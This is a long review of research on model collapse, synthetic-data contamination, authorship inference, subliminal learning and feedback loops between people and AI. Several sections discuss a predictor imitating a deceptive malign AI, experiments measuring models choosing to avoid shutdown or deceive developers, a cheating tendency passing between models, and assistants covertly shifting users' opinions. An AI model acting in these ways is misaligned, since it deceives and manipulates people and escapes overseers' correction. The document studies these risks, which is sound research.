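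Classification can fail even when people keep contributing labels. Amin and colleagues studied the task of finding the cut-off on a line that separates two classes. In each round the developer adds new examples, some labelled correctly and some labelled by the current model, and fits the next model to all the examples without knowing which are which. They proved that the error can stop falling once the model supplies more than half of the new labels. Where the model is wrong, most of the new labels repeat its mistake, so the best fit to the data may preserve it. They also constructed learning methods that reach the right answer at any level of contamination by model labels, but did not account for how much computation these methods need.

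### How much fresh human data is enough

For estimating an average, the same team worked out how fast the error falls when a share α of each new batch is synthetic. Over *t* rounds, it shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/t if α is at most one half

1/t^(2(1 − α)) if α is larger

Halving the error requires doubling the number of rounds when half the new data are synthetic, quadrupling it at 75%, and multiplying it by 32 at 90%. At 100%, the error never falls below the first model's, and training on only the original human batch would work better than pooling everything.

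Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, found a similar trade-off for image generators retrained each generation on a mix of fresh data and the current model's output. If the fresh share is *a*, an error made *m* generations ago is multiplied by (1 − *a*)^(2m). If every generation adds an equal error, the total settles at about 5.3 times a single generation's error when 10% of the data are fresh, 1.3 times at 50%, and 1.01 times at 90%. In a simulation over 20 generations, the generated data spread out more and more at 10%, degraded moderately but kept their overall structure at 50%, and stayed stable at 90%. The theory assumes that each generation makes only small errors.

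Fresh data also has to counteract the generation settings. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, describe the balance with an equation in which human data pull the model towards the human distribution while sampling at low temperature pushes it towards the likelier options. Applying it to the invented sign-offs ("Thanks", "Best" and "Cheers" at 60/30/10), with a temperature of one half and no training error, gives these long-run shares:

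| Human share of new data | Where the sign-offs settle |
|---|---|
| 90% | 62/29/9 |
| 50% | 77/17/5 |
| 10% | 96/3/1 |
| None | 100/0/0 |

Even a 10% share of human data keeps "Cheers" from disappearing, but only at a tenth of its true frequency. At a temperature of one, any constant share of human data would eventually restore the 60/30/10 split.

Marchi and colleagues also derived a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. It rises steeply as the rarest outcome becomes rarer. At a temperature of one, the formula requires over 200 human records per synthetic record if the rarest outcome has a probability of 10%, and over two million if it has a probability of one in a thousand. No developer could meet such a requirement, but it is sufficient, not necessary, and a much lower ratio is enough in the sign-off example. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) gives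 a similarly strict condition for keeping every later model close to the first, requiring exponentially less synthetic than real data. By contrast, *Model non-collapse* finds that a lasting chance of drawing real samples in each batch is enough for estimating the frequencies of a fixed list of outcomes.

In these results, a steady supply of human data limits how far old errors can build up, but they don't establish a single safe percentage. Marchi and colleagues' work suggests that the amount needed depends on the rarest case a developer wants to keep.

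### Models that train on one another

A web crawl contains the output of many companies' models, so a model trained on it may learn from its competitors as well as from its own earlier versions. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. Some points in the network, called stable sources, never change. They may be human data or models that have stopped updating.

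They proved, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, that the pattern of arrows determines which models collapse. A model that trains only on its own output drifts without limit. Any model that learns from it also collapses, even one that draws on a stable source as well. A model that never trains directly on human data can still remain stable if it trains on the output of another model that has a stable source and no unstable ones.

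The practical danger in this framework is an isolated loop whose output enters everyone else's data. Most commercial language models have some path back to human text, which is reassuring. However, the theory assumes that all the models are learning the same population, and it concerns overall error. Wu and colleagues cite work by Vu and colleagues (2025) on linear models that all learn from one another. These models can perform better while becoming more alike, which would be a loss if they had preserved different rare cases.

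### Which regime the web resembles

Replacement describes the web poorly, because new pages join the old ones and developers don't delete their archives after each release. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that the training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 2 trillion in the second and 15 trillion in the third. No developer can train on everything, so the fixed budget is probably the closest of the three regimes, except that people keep writing new text.

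The archive offers less protection for anything recent. It contains no human uses of a word coined this year, so what a model learns about that word depends on this year's mixture of human and machine-written text. Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on that model's latest output may also come much closer to replacement than the web does.

It is uncertain how much new text is machine-written. Wu and colleagues cite evidence of synthetic material in web content, benchmark data sets and the annotations that crowd workers supply as human judgments. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have to presume any large crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree. In Amin and colleagues' formula, α is the synthetic share of the data a developer trains on after filtering and weighting, so a reliable percentage for the web still wouldn't give its value. Many texts are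 also hard to classify as human or synthetic, such as a chatbot's draft that a person has rewritten, or a file in which a programmer accepted some lines from a feature like Cursor's Tab and typed others.

Filtering requires a way to recognise synthetic text. Established detectors look for text that is unusually probable according to a reference model. SynthSentry scores a whole collection instead of single documents, so errors on individual documents partly cancel out. It measures the variety of vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models differ on each text, then calculates how far the collection is from human text written before generative models were widely used.

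In small English-language tests, the score ranked collections by their degree of contamination, with little loss of accuracy on unseen families of generators. Setting a threshold was harder. The simplest method flagged clean collections four times as often as intended, though a more careful calibration brought the rate close to its target. The team couldn't show that filtering improves a model, because contamination didn't measurably reduce accuracy in their experiment, but they did find a risk in removing more text than was synthetic.

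A filter that mistakes an unusual human genre for machine output would remove data that accumulation is supposed to preserve. Legal, clinical and programming texts are naturally repetitive, so Myakala and colleagues tested them separately for false alarms. Fluent synthetic text is more likely to get through the filter, because a capable model uses a broad vocabulary even though it produces fewer rare word sequences.

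Provenance records, which give a text's source and date, avoid some of this guesswork. The simplest is a reliable date, since text from before generative models were widely used needs no detector. With such records, a developer can give the original human data extra weight, which Amin and colleagues show can work better than treating all data alike when contamination is high. Xie and Hu also mention watermarks, hidden signals that a model embeds in its output, but these identify only text from models whose developers add them. Plain accumulation needs no records, because the model trains on everything. Records of authorship cannot remove the influence a predictor has on the data by changing how people behave.

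### What benchmark scores can show

Frontier models have continued to score higher on public benchmarks as synthetic text has spread. This is good evidence that they are not undergoing the general collapse Shumailov and colleagues observed when model outputs replaced the original training data, in which each generation was worse than the last at ordinary language. Such a decline would be hard to hide in commercial models.

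The scores don't measure how well the same models would have done if trained only on human data. Developers improve their architectures, filter their data and add other kinds of training, and the gains from these changes could easily hide the floor that Dohmatob and colleagues describe.

They are even less informative about rare cases, which affect an average so little that a small improvement elsewhere would hide their loss. A test of the CelebA models that checked only whether the faces were recognisable and varied by gender would have missed the loss of glasses.

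## When a model of people learns from machine-written text

Collapse theory compares a model with a fixed standard, human writing. It treats machine text as a distorted copy of that writing and measures how far the copies drift from it. But training scores a model on how well it predicts whatever text the data set contains. If machines wrote a large part of that text, the best prediction of the next word is often what a machine would write.

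Few passages come with a reliable record of who wrote them, so a model has to infer the author from the passage itself. A good predictor then weights its forecast by the possible authors:

P(next word) = P(human author) × P(next word from a human) + P(machine author) × P(next word from a machine)

where every probability takes the text so far into account. The weights depend on how much machine text there is and on what the passage is like. Suppose, to invent some figures, that one human passage in 1,000 reaches some high standard and one machine passage in ten does. The chance that a machine wrote a given passage is then:

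| Machine share of all text | Chance for a passage with no telling features | Chance for a very good passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |

Chess went through this change early. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that an exceptionally strong game most likely came from human players in 1990 but almost certainly came from a computer by 2022.

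A model of people can avoid this if it can tell human and machine authors apart. It can then learn the habits of each separately, and a prompt that clearly comes from a person will bring out the human ones. Where the text doesn't show which kind of author wrote it, the model blends their habits. In the sign-off example, an accepted "Thanks" is identical to a typed one, so the model learns 80/15/5 and cannot recover 60/30/10.

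### How well models infer authorship

Current models are good at this inference when asked to make it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models one document at a time, with no tools or samples for comparison. Each model judged whether a person or an AI wrote the prose, and whether a person or an AI supplied the ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right for 27% of 860 sampled documents. GPT-5.2, from 2025, did so for 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 91%.

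Some models can also tell which company's AI wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from OpenAI, Google and its own developer, Anthropic, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other companies. A model's success at identifying human authors depends on how much they have published. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but of under 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown. A model may therefore be able to forecast a particular person if that person is a prolific author, but for nearly everyone else it can only forecast a type of person.

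These tests asked for an explicit judgment with reasons. Asking for reasons raised one model's accuracy about ideas by more than 10 percentage points on documents that combined human ideas with AI prose. A model that is just continuing a text may make the inference less accurately, and Desai and colleagues didn't measure how much the inference changes what a model writes.

### A model that predicts itself

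A language model writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text, and predicting again, so its output becomes its input. Hubinger and colleagues consider what happens if the model recognises that input as its own. They expect recognition to be easier than perfect imitation, because some things are easier to check than to produce. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product may be infeasible.

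When a model predicts its own output, its forecast is correct whatever probabilities it gives, because those probabilities produce the output. The model's own error, the part of log loss above the entropy, is therefore zero. This is true of a model that gives "Thanks" a probability of 60% and of one that gives "Cheers" a probability of 100%. Self-fulfilling forecasts also cause their own accuracy, but through people's reactions, which play no part here.

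Training doesn't determine what a model should do when it has to continue its own text. The machine-written text in its training data came from earlier models with fixed habits, so predictions of that text can be wrong like any others. The problem arises when the model is in use, and how serious it is depends on the rule the model learned. It may have learned to continue any text as though it had been found on the internet, or to continue its own text with whatever it would write next. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers can hide from a capable model that it wrote its input, so they hope the model will learn to treat that text like any other. They consider the problem minor because a model that only echoes itself is useless and developers have a commercial reason to fix it.

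### A model that predicts other AI systems

They worry more about a model that predicts some other AI system, and particularly a dangerous one. Their argument has five premises:

1. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, produces a model of the process that generated the data. That process includes the world, the people and machines that write in it, and the way a developer collects their text. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a camera pointed at the world.
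2. A prompt acts as evidence. The model infers what sort of world and author would have produced it, then continues accordingly.
3. AI systems write a growing share of the text that such a camera picks up.
4. The better the text that a prompt calls for, the likelier an AI author becomes. Past the level that people could plausibly reach, an AI is the main remaining explanation.
5. Some of the AI systems that might exist would want to manipulate their readers, and a competent imitation of one could do harm.

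Suppose somebody prompts a model for a document dated next year that completely solves the problem of making advanced AI safe. People are very unlikely to produce one by then, so the model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having written it to mislead readers, and generate its best guess at what such an AI would write. This can happen even if the training data contains no examples of malign AI and the model isn't superhuman, just as a person can try to imitate a manipulator cleverer than themselves.

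A little arithmetic shows how the risk depends on the request. Let *m* be the probability that the model gives to a malign superintelligence already existing, and assume that such a system would certainly produce the text in question. Let *h* be the probability that people would produce it. Then

chance of a malign author ≈ m / (m + h)

With *m* at one in 10,000, the risk is about 1% for a request that people would fulfil one time in 100, and about 99% for one they would fulfil one time in a million. Describing a world without advanced AI in the prompt lowers the risk only to a point, because a superintelligence that already exists could have faked the description too.

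Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the problem with text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. The model generated a bland article under the title "The future of AI", and when they had it complete the words "This article was written by", the completion was "an AI writer". When the same words came directly after the title, without the article, the completion was "[Sophia]", which suggests that the article changed the prediction. But they note that OpenAI had fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards identifying itself as an AI. The exact output also changed when they tried again later. The transcript was weak evidence even in 2023, and the results on authorship inference now support the second premise much better.

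The first and fifth premises are harder to accept. Developers now give most language models extensive further training, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model trained on human ratings is still best described as a predictor. They also assume that reading an imitation of a malign superintelligence is always fatal. That is a cautious assumption for testing remedies, but a weak model's imitation might be poor. The assumption that the malign system would certainly produce the requested text is also a worst case, and any lower probability reduces the risk in proportion.

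Even a milder version of the argument is a problem for anyone who wants to forecast people. A model asked what a customer would write in a complaint may produce what the customer's chatbot would write. If chatbots write most recorded complaints, that forecast is accurate, but it reveals less about the customer.

### Older data, cleaner data and smaller requests

One proposed remedy is to train only on text from before capable AI existed. This lowers the probability that an AI wrote the training text, but Hubinger and colleagues concede that it excludes a great deal of useful data. A model of people would also lack information about habits formed after the cut-off.

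Training on everything and then prompting for a text from the past avoids that drawback, but the model may not treat the date as genuine. Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Three of the strongest models changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on whether the prose came from AI, and at most four on whether the ideas did, no more than when they judged the same document twice. They evidently relied more on the writing than on the date, so an old date on a prompt would probably do little to change their guess either. A weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, switched 29 of its verdicts on ideas to AI.

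Strong models still occasionally misjudge a text because of its apparent date. Opus 5.5's accuracy on AI-written prose with human ideas fell from 80% to 35% when it reasoned that the text must predate language models.

Another remedy is to remove AI-written text from the training data. Ideally, the model would then learn that AI systems exist but that their writing never reaches its data set. Detectors miss some machine text, though, and any that gets through is evidence against that rule. Even a perfect filter on prose would miss an AI's ideas written up by a person. Gemini 4 Argon recognised only 30% of such ideas as coming from an AI, although Fable 5.2 recognised 98%. Hubinger and colleagues think that missing these ideas may be fatal to the remedy, because a malign AI could get people to write what it wanted. They also make a more modest suggestion, which is to mark training text with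 its date and web address. A user could then ask for text from a particular source, as long as the labels weren't faked.

The last option is to request only what people could plausibly have written, and to stop making requests more ambitious once the answers stop improving. Splitting a large task into many small requests helps less than it might seem to, because if each request has an independent chance *p* of drawing on a malign author, about 1/*p* requests will on average include one. Asking for less means giving up whatever a general-purpose model could do beyond human ability. A model of people loses little, because users only want ordinary human behaviour from it. But asking for ordinary text doesn't lower the machine-written share of that text, which in the table rises from 1% to 50% with no change in quality.

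### Text about AI and text about its users

If a model takes the author to be an AI, its forecast should depend on what it has learned about AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers.

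| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Part of the difference lasted through later safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen the well-behaved examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The harmful documents had a less lasting effect. After the same safety training, the model that had seen them did better than the ordinary one.

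This is good evidence that small models behave the way AI has been described to them when a prompt casts them as an AI. It doesn't test whether a model would infer on its own that an AI is speaking, because the prompt specified that. It also doesn't test the effect of removing AI-written text, since the filter removed text *about* AI, whoever wrote it. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting.

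Machine-written descriptions of people can also change what a model expects of people. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, had one model write four sets of about 12,000 documents on how people use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks but gave the users different motives. They fine-tuned a copy of another model, Qwen3-32B, on each set. The copy trained on stories of exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. The model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when those stories made up only 1% of the fine-tuning text.

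In a game where players gain by trusting each other with money, this copy sent an average of $0.08 out of $10 to a person with a record of returning little, and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. A second model family showed the same preference much less strongly, sending $3.50 to the device and $1.50 to the person. Conduct didn't always match expectations. With no record to go on, the distrustful Qwen copy sent more than the original model did. Kumar and colleagues point out that this could create a loop in which people use models, reports describe that use, and the next models train on those reports.

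### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The documents in those experiments stated the belief that the model picked up. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it, and named the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model, instructed to love cats, continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards anything except numbers and separators. A "student" copy of the same model, without the instruction, then trains on the lists and becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

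In their own tests on Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 lists, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when the student trained and answered under the model's default instructions. Removing those instructions before asking cut the figure to 12.9%. The effect also vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on, so they called it fragile.

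Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the student's starting weights. If two models start with the same weights, an adjustment that makes one prefer cats also slightly changes the numbers it generates, and a student that learns to copy those numbers moves towards the same adjustment. A student that starts with different weights may learn to copy the numbers through a change unrelated to cats. Their experiments fit this explanation, as a preference for owls passed between copies of one base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

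The limit turns out to be less strict than that. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on small models and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal ended up stronger than that of every comparison student. They found transfer between unrelated models too, though it was usually far weaker:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
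|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

They also found transfer when they trained all the weights, contrary to what Nief and colleagues found. In one model family, much of the effect remained when they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same overall frequencies. The strongest transfer between different models often needed so much training that the student's general language ability got worse.

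The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A student model trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27% to 60%. Another student, trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. The chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which a web crawl doesn't record, so the letter-counting result better indicates what can happen when a model learns from text alone.

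None of this requires the student to infer who wrote its data. It is a separate way for machine text to shape a model, and a filter for objectionable content can't stop it. The risk looks greatest when a company keeps fine-tuning one base model on output from versions of that same model. A new model trained from scratch on a mixed crawl is much less likely to inherit anything, because it shares no starting weights with the models that wrote the text and their output makes up only part of its data.

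### Machine answers in surveys and crowd work

Machine-written text can also enter data from surveys and paid crowd work, even though researchers recruit people specifically to get human answers. A participant paid by the task can paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer. That answer then enters the data set labeled as human, and provenance records make the problem worse because they list a person as the source.

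*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era? (2026)* surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed answers written by language models, and among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. Most of the 44 excluded such answers, but six (13.6%) kept some without any special treatment. These figures are shares of researchers, so they don't show what fraction of answers came from machines, and they omit any machine-written answers the researchers failed to notice.

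Machine answers can distort surveys because they differ from human ones. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites earlier findings that they are less varied, more positive and closer to some political views than to others. Suppose 10% of people hold a minority opinion and chatbots never express it. If chatbots supply a fifth of the answers, the survey result will be 8%. Recruiting more participants narrows the margin of error around 8% without correcting the figure, and a model trained on the survey will look accurate when tested on held-back answers from the same source. The error could spread to later models if developers use such surveys as reference data to keep those models' answers close to people's.

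*A Penny for Your Prompts* describes experiments in which Veselovsky and colleagues blocked copying and pasting and displayed questions as images, which reduced participants' estimated chatbot use but didn't eliminate it. Researchers who check answers by eye rely mainly on style. Of the 44 who did so, 64% mentioned writing that sounded like AI, and 43% mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic. A participant who reads a chatbot's answer, agrees with it and retypes it in plainer words would pass such checks, and the opinion they submit may still be their own.

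## How AI text changes what people write and believe, and returns in their data

People can pick up an opinion from a chatbot and later write it down unaided, so filters for machine writing don't catch the chatbot's influence. How much this matters depends on how far people move towards what a model suggests, which experimenters have measured fairly well, and on whether the next model, trained on what they write, passes the change on to more people, which is much harder to test.

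### Writing assistants that lean one way

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Its suggestions favored the view that social media is good for society in one group and bad in the other. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, request another or ignore it. Afterwards, 500 other people judged the opinions in each sentence of the replies, and the participants answered a survey about their own views. The team separated the main survey question from the writing task so that participants would be less likely to give the answer they thought the experimenters wanted.

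*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to produce a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong bias. In early trials, when a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model followed the participant, as a good text predictor should. So the researchers inserted a hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to return the model to its assigned side. An ordinary assistant would probably agree with its user more often and so have less influence. But Jakesch and colleagues point out that a commercial model may favour some opinions by accident, without its developers knowing.

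In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues describe two later preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised tests in education. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The second experiment, with 1,097 people, also recorded attitudes beforehand, so it could measure changes in each person as well as differences between groups. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote had more effect than similar material shown as static text, and warning people about the bias didn't reduce the effect. Scientific American reported that participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their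 own views.

About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. Deleting accepted suggestions, as in the sign-off example, would leave these people's posts unchanged, because they typed every word themselves.

The experiments measured the half-point shift soon after a single writing task, so it may not last. But a biased model reaches everyone who uses it, many more people than a friend can influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a single biased model could sway a whole population on a policy question.

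### How a small human bias grows

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied a model whose bias came from human data, rather than being chosen by researchers as in the writing experiments. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new arrays, where it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

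To find out where the extra bias came from, they trained the network again on other sets of labels:

| Labels used for training | "More sad" among the labels | "More sad" among the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 51% |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 53% | 53% |
| Participants' answers | 53% | 65% |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 53% | 100% |

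The network exaggerated the lean more when the labels were noisier. When labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the best forecast for every array is a 53% chance of "more sad". Reporting that probability would reproduce the human lean exactly, but a network that has to choose one answer will be right most often if it always chooses "more sad". The model that labelled photographs of healthcare workers exaggerated the share of nurses for the same reason.

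A new group of 50 people then worked with the network trained on participants' answers. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot focused on the first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's. Before working with the network, these participants had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The share averaged 56.3% while they worked with it, rising from 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials to 61.4% in the last. The effect was large (*d* = 0.84, an average change of 0.84 standard deviations).

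Answers from other people had no such effect. When participants saw human answers, their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.6% to 51.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also changed their minds in 11% of their disagreements with other people, compared with 33% of their disagreements with the network.

Two further groups saw mislabeled answers. The group that saw the network's answers labeled as human ended at 55.3%, and the group that saw human answers labeled as AI ended at 54.6%. So the network influenced people partly because its answers were more biased and consistent, and partly because people gave more weight to answers they thought came from an AI.

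The experiment covers one pass from people to a network and back to people. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the third group's answers, so they didn't test whether the bias grows over several generations. It plausibly would, since that group's last answers were more biased than those used to train the first network. But the first group had largely corrected its own bias after the first 25 trials without help, and people might do the same between model releases.

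People absorbed only part of an AI's bias in a second task, where 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overstated the percentage by 25 percentage points on average. After 30 trials with it, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher than before, and in a longer follow-up with 50 people the bias averaged 5 points. An algorithm that was always right cut people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two algorithms had equally large effects relative to people's starting performance.

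The third task used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants were shown six faces, each with a different combination of race and gender, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. The pictures appeared in sets of three, each shown for only 1.5 seconds. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share who picked the white man went from 28% to 27%. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last.

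In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task with the help of recommendations that contained a systematic error. Some then did the same task without help and carried the error over. This matters for the behaviour route because an assistant's bias can also affect work people do without it.

AI's influence can also run against what people already believed. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes experiments in which people chose character traits for men and women after seeing an AI's recommendations. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that went against them reversed the pattern. The effect was very large, accounting in one experiment for about 60% of the variation that other factors didn't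 explain (partial η² = 0.60). Because people could see the AI's advice when they chose, their choices may reflect compliance more than belief. A company that logs its users' choices would record them as human data in either case.

### Changes in vocabulary

Outside the laboratory, the clearest sign of AI's influence on writing is in word counts. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) cites several large studies of scientific articles and abstracts that found shifts in word frequencies and more of the stylistic markers associated with language models. Similar analyses found such markers in academic presentations. The paper also cites an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), whose title reports that AI suggestions push writing towards Western styles and diminish its cultural nuances. Jakesch and colleagues cite findings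 that people who write with older word-suggestion tools also produce shorter, more predictable texts.

Word counts like these don't separate the two routes. A word that chatbots favour can become more common in abstracts because chatbots drafted the abstracts, or because researchers have read so much chatbot prose that they now use the word themselves. Speech separates the routes better because people can't paste chatbot text into a conversation, though a conference speaker may be reading from a script that a model drafted. The best evidence would be a change in unscripted speech, preferably among people whose chatbot use is known. Without it, word counts show that the language in the record has changed, but not how much of the change people would reproduce on their own.

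### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that repeated influence between people and language models would end in lock-in, a state in which a belief has become dominant and no longer yields to contrary evidence. The mechanism is double counting. Suppose someone roughly measures a bridge, gets 100 metres, and mentions the figure to a chatbot whose developer trains the next version on users' conversations. When the same person asks the new version for the bridge's length, it answers 100 metres. If they take this as independent confirmation, they become more confident although nobody has measured the bridge again, and their greater confidence enters the next training set.

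In the formal model, *N* agents estimate an unknown number. One is an AI and the other *N* − 1 are its users, each of whom takes a new noisy measurement every round. Each agent's belief consists of a best estimate and a precision, which is one divided by the variance and measures the agent's confidence. Bayes' theorem combines independent estimates by averaging them, weighted by precision, and adding their precisions. The agents follow this rule, but they see only one another's combined beliefs, not the measurements behind them, so they can't tell when another agent's belief already includes their own.

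A trust matrix **W** records how seriously each agent takes the others. An entry of 0 means that one agent ignores another, 1 means that it accepts the other's stated precision in full, and 0.1 means that it counts a tenth of it. Precisions then change according to

**q**ₜ₊₁ = **p**ₜ₊₁ + **W** **q**ₜ

where **p** holds the precision that each agent has from its own measurements and **q** the precision of its combined belief. In the version for chatbots, the users don't talk to one another, so the matrix has only two different entries apart from zeros:

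| | Trust in the AI | Trust in each user |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0 | λ₁ |
| Each user | λ₂ | 0 |

Here λ₁ stands for how strongly the AI learns from its users, and λ₂ for how far users believe the AI.

Now follow one unit of precision from each user. The AI discounts each unit to λ₁ and adds them up, which gives (*N* − 1)λ₁. Each user discounts that total by λ₂. What comes back to each user for every unit sent is therefore

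(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is below 1, each echo is weaker than the one before and new measurements eventually correct the group. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially, while a user's own record grows by only one measurement a round, so early opinions outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that in this case the beliefs have zero probability of converging on the true value. (Their theorem as printed refers to the average of each agent's private measurements, which always converges on the truth, but the proof concerns the combined beliefs.) At exactly 1, the group still converges on the truth but becomes overconfident on the way.

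With *N* = 101 there are 100 users, so the threshold is 100λ₁λ₂ = 1, which holds when both trust values are 0.1. The loop therefore crosses the threshold when the AI and its users count slightly more than a tenth of each other's stated confidence. At 0.11 each, the return is 1.21. After 50 trips from users to AI and back, the precision from the first round of measurements has grown about 14,000-fold, while each user's own record contains only about 100 measurements. At 0.09 each, the return is 0.81. One unit of precision then grows to a total of about 5.3 units, so users are overconfident but can still learn.

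The theorem counts any belief that isn't exactly true as "false", so the result is less alarming than it sounds. In the example with 0.11, if the AI takes no measurements itself, the group locks into a belief about as accurate as the average of 2,100 measurements. Its typical error is about 2% of the error in a single measurement. That figure depends on users making independent mistakes. If most of them start with the same misconception, averaging won't remove it, and they will be too confident to use better evidence by the time it arrives. Lock-in is most dangerous for such shared errors and for questions where the right answer changes.

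The threshold may also be harder to reach than the case of 101 agents suggests. In the formula, the AI treats each additional user as additional evidence, so more users make lock-in more likely. If the AI instead averages its users' confidence, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than themselves, regardless of how many users there were. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group gets larger, and that fact-checking and sources of model ability that don't depend on human opinion work against lock-in.

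### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also tried the loop with opinions expressed in words. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The opinions came from four posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, on topics such as population decline and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. In each round, the authority received the group's opinions and gave its own, and the simulated people updated theirs. GPT-4.1 placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

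Diversity fell on all four topics, and each group ended near an extreme, about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the agents started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all of them were around 0.9. Extreme outcomes appeared in all eight runs.

The instructions probably contributed to this. The prompt described the authority as having expertise. It also required agents to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words without calling the issue complex, which makes moderate positions hard to hold. Because GPT-4.1-Nano generated every participant's responses, the agents may also have drifted towards that model's own leanings on the topic, which would be a property of the model and not of the loop. The agents received no new evidence, so the simulation shows convergence but can't show that a belief resists correction. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing this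 in later simulations.

### Real conversations in WildChat
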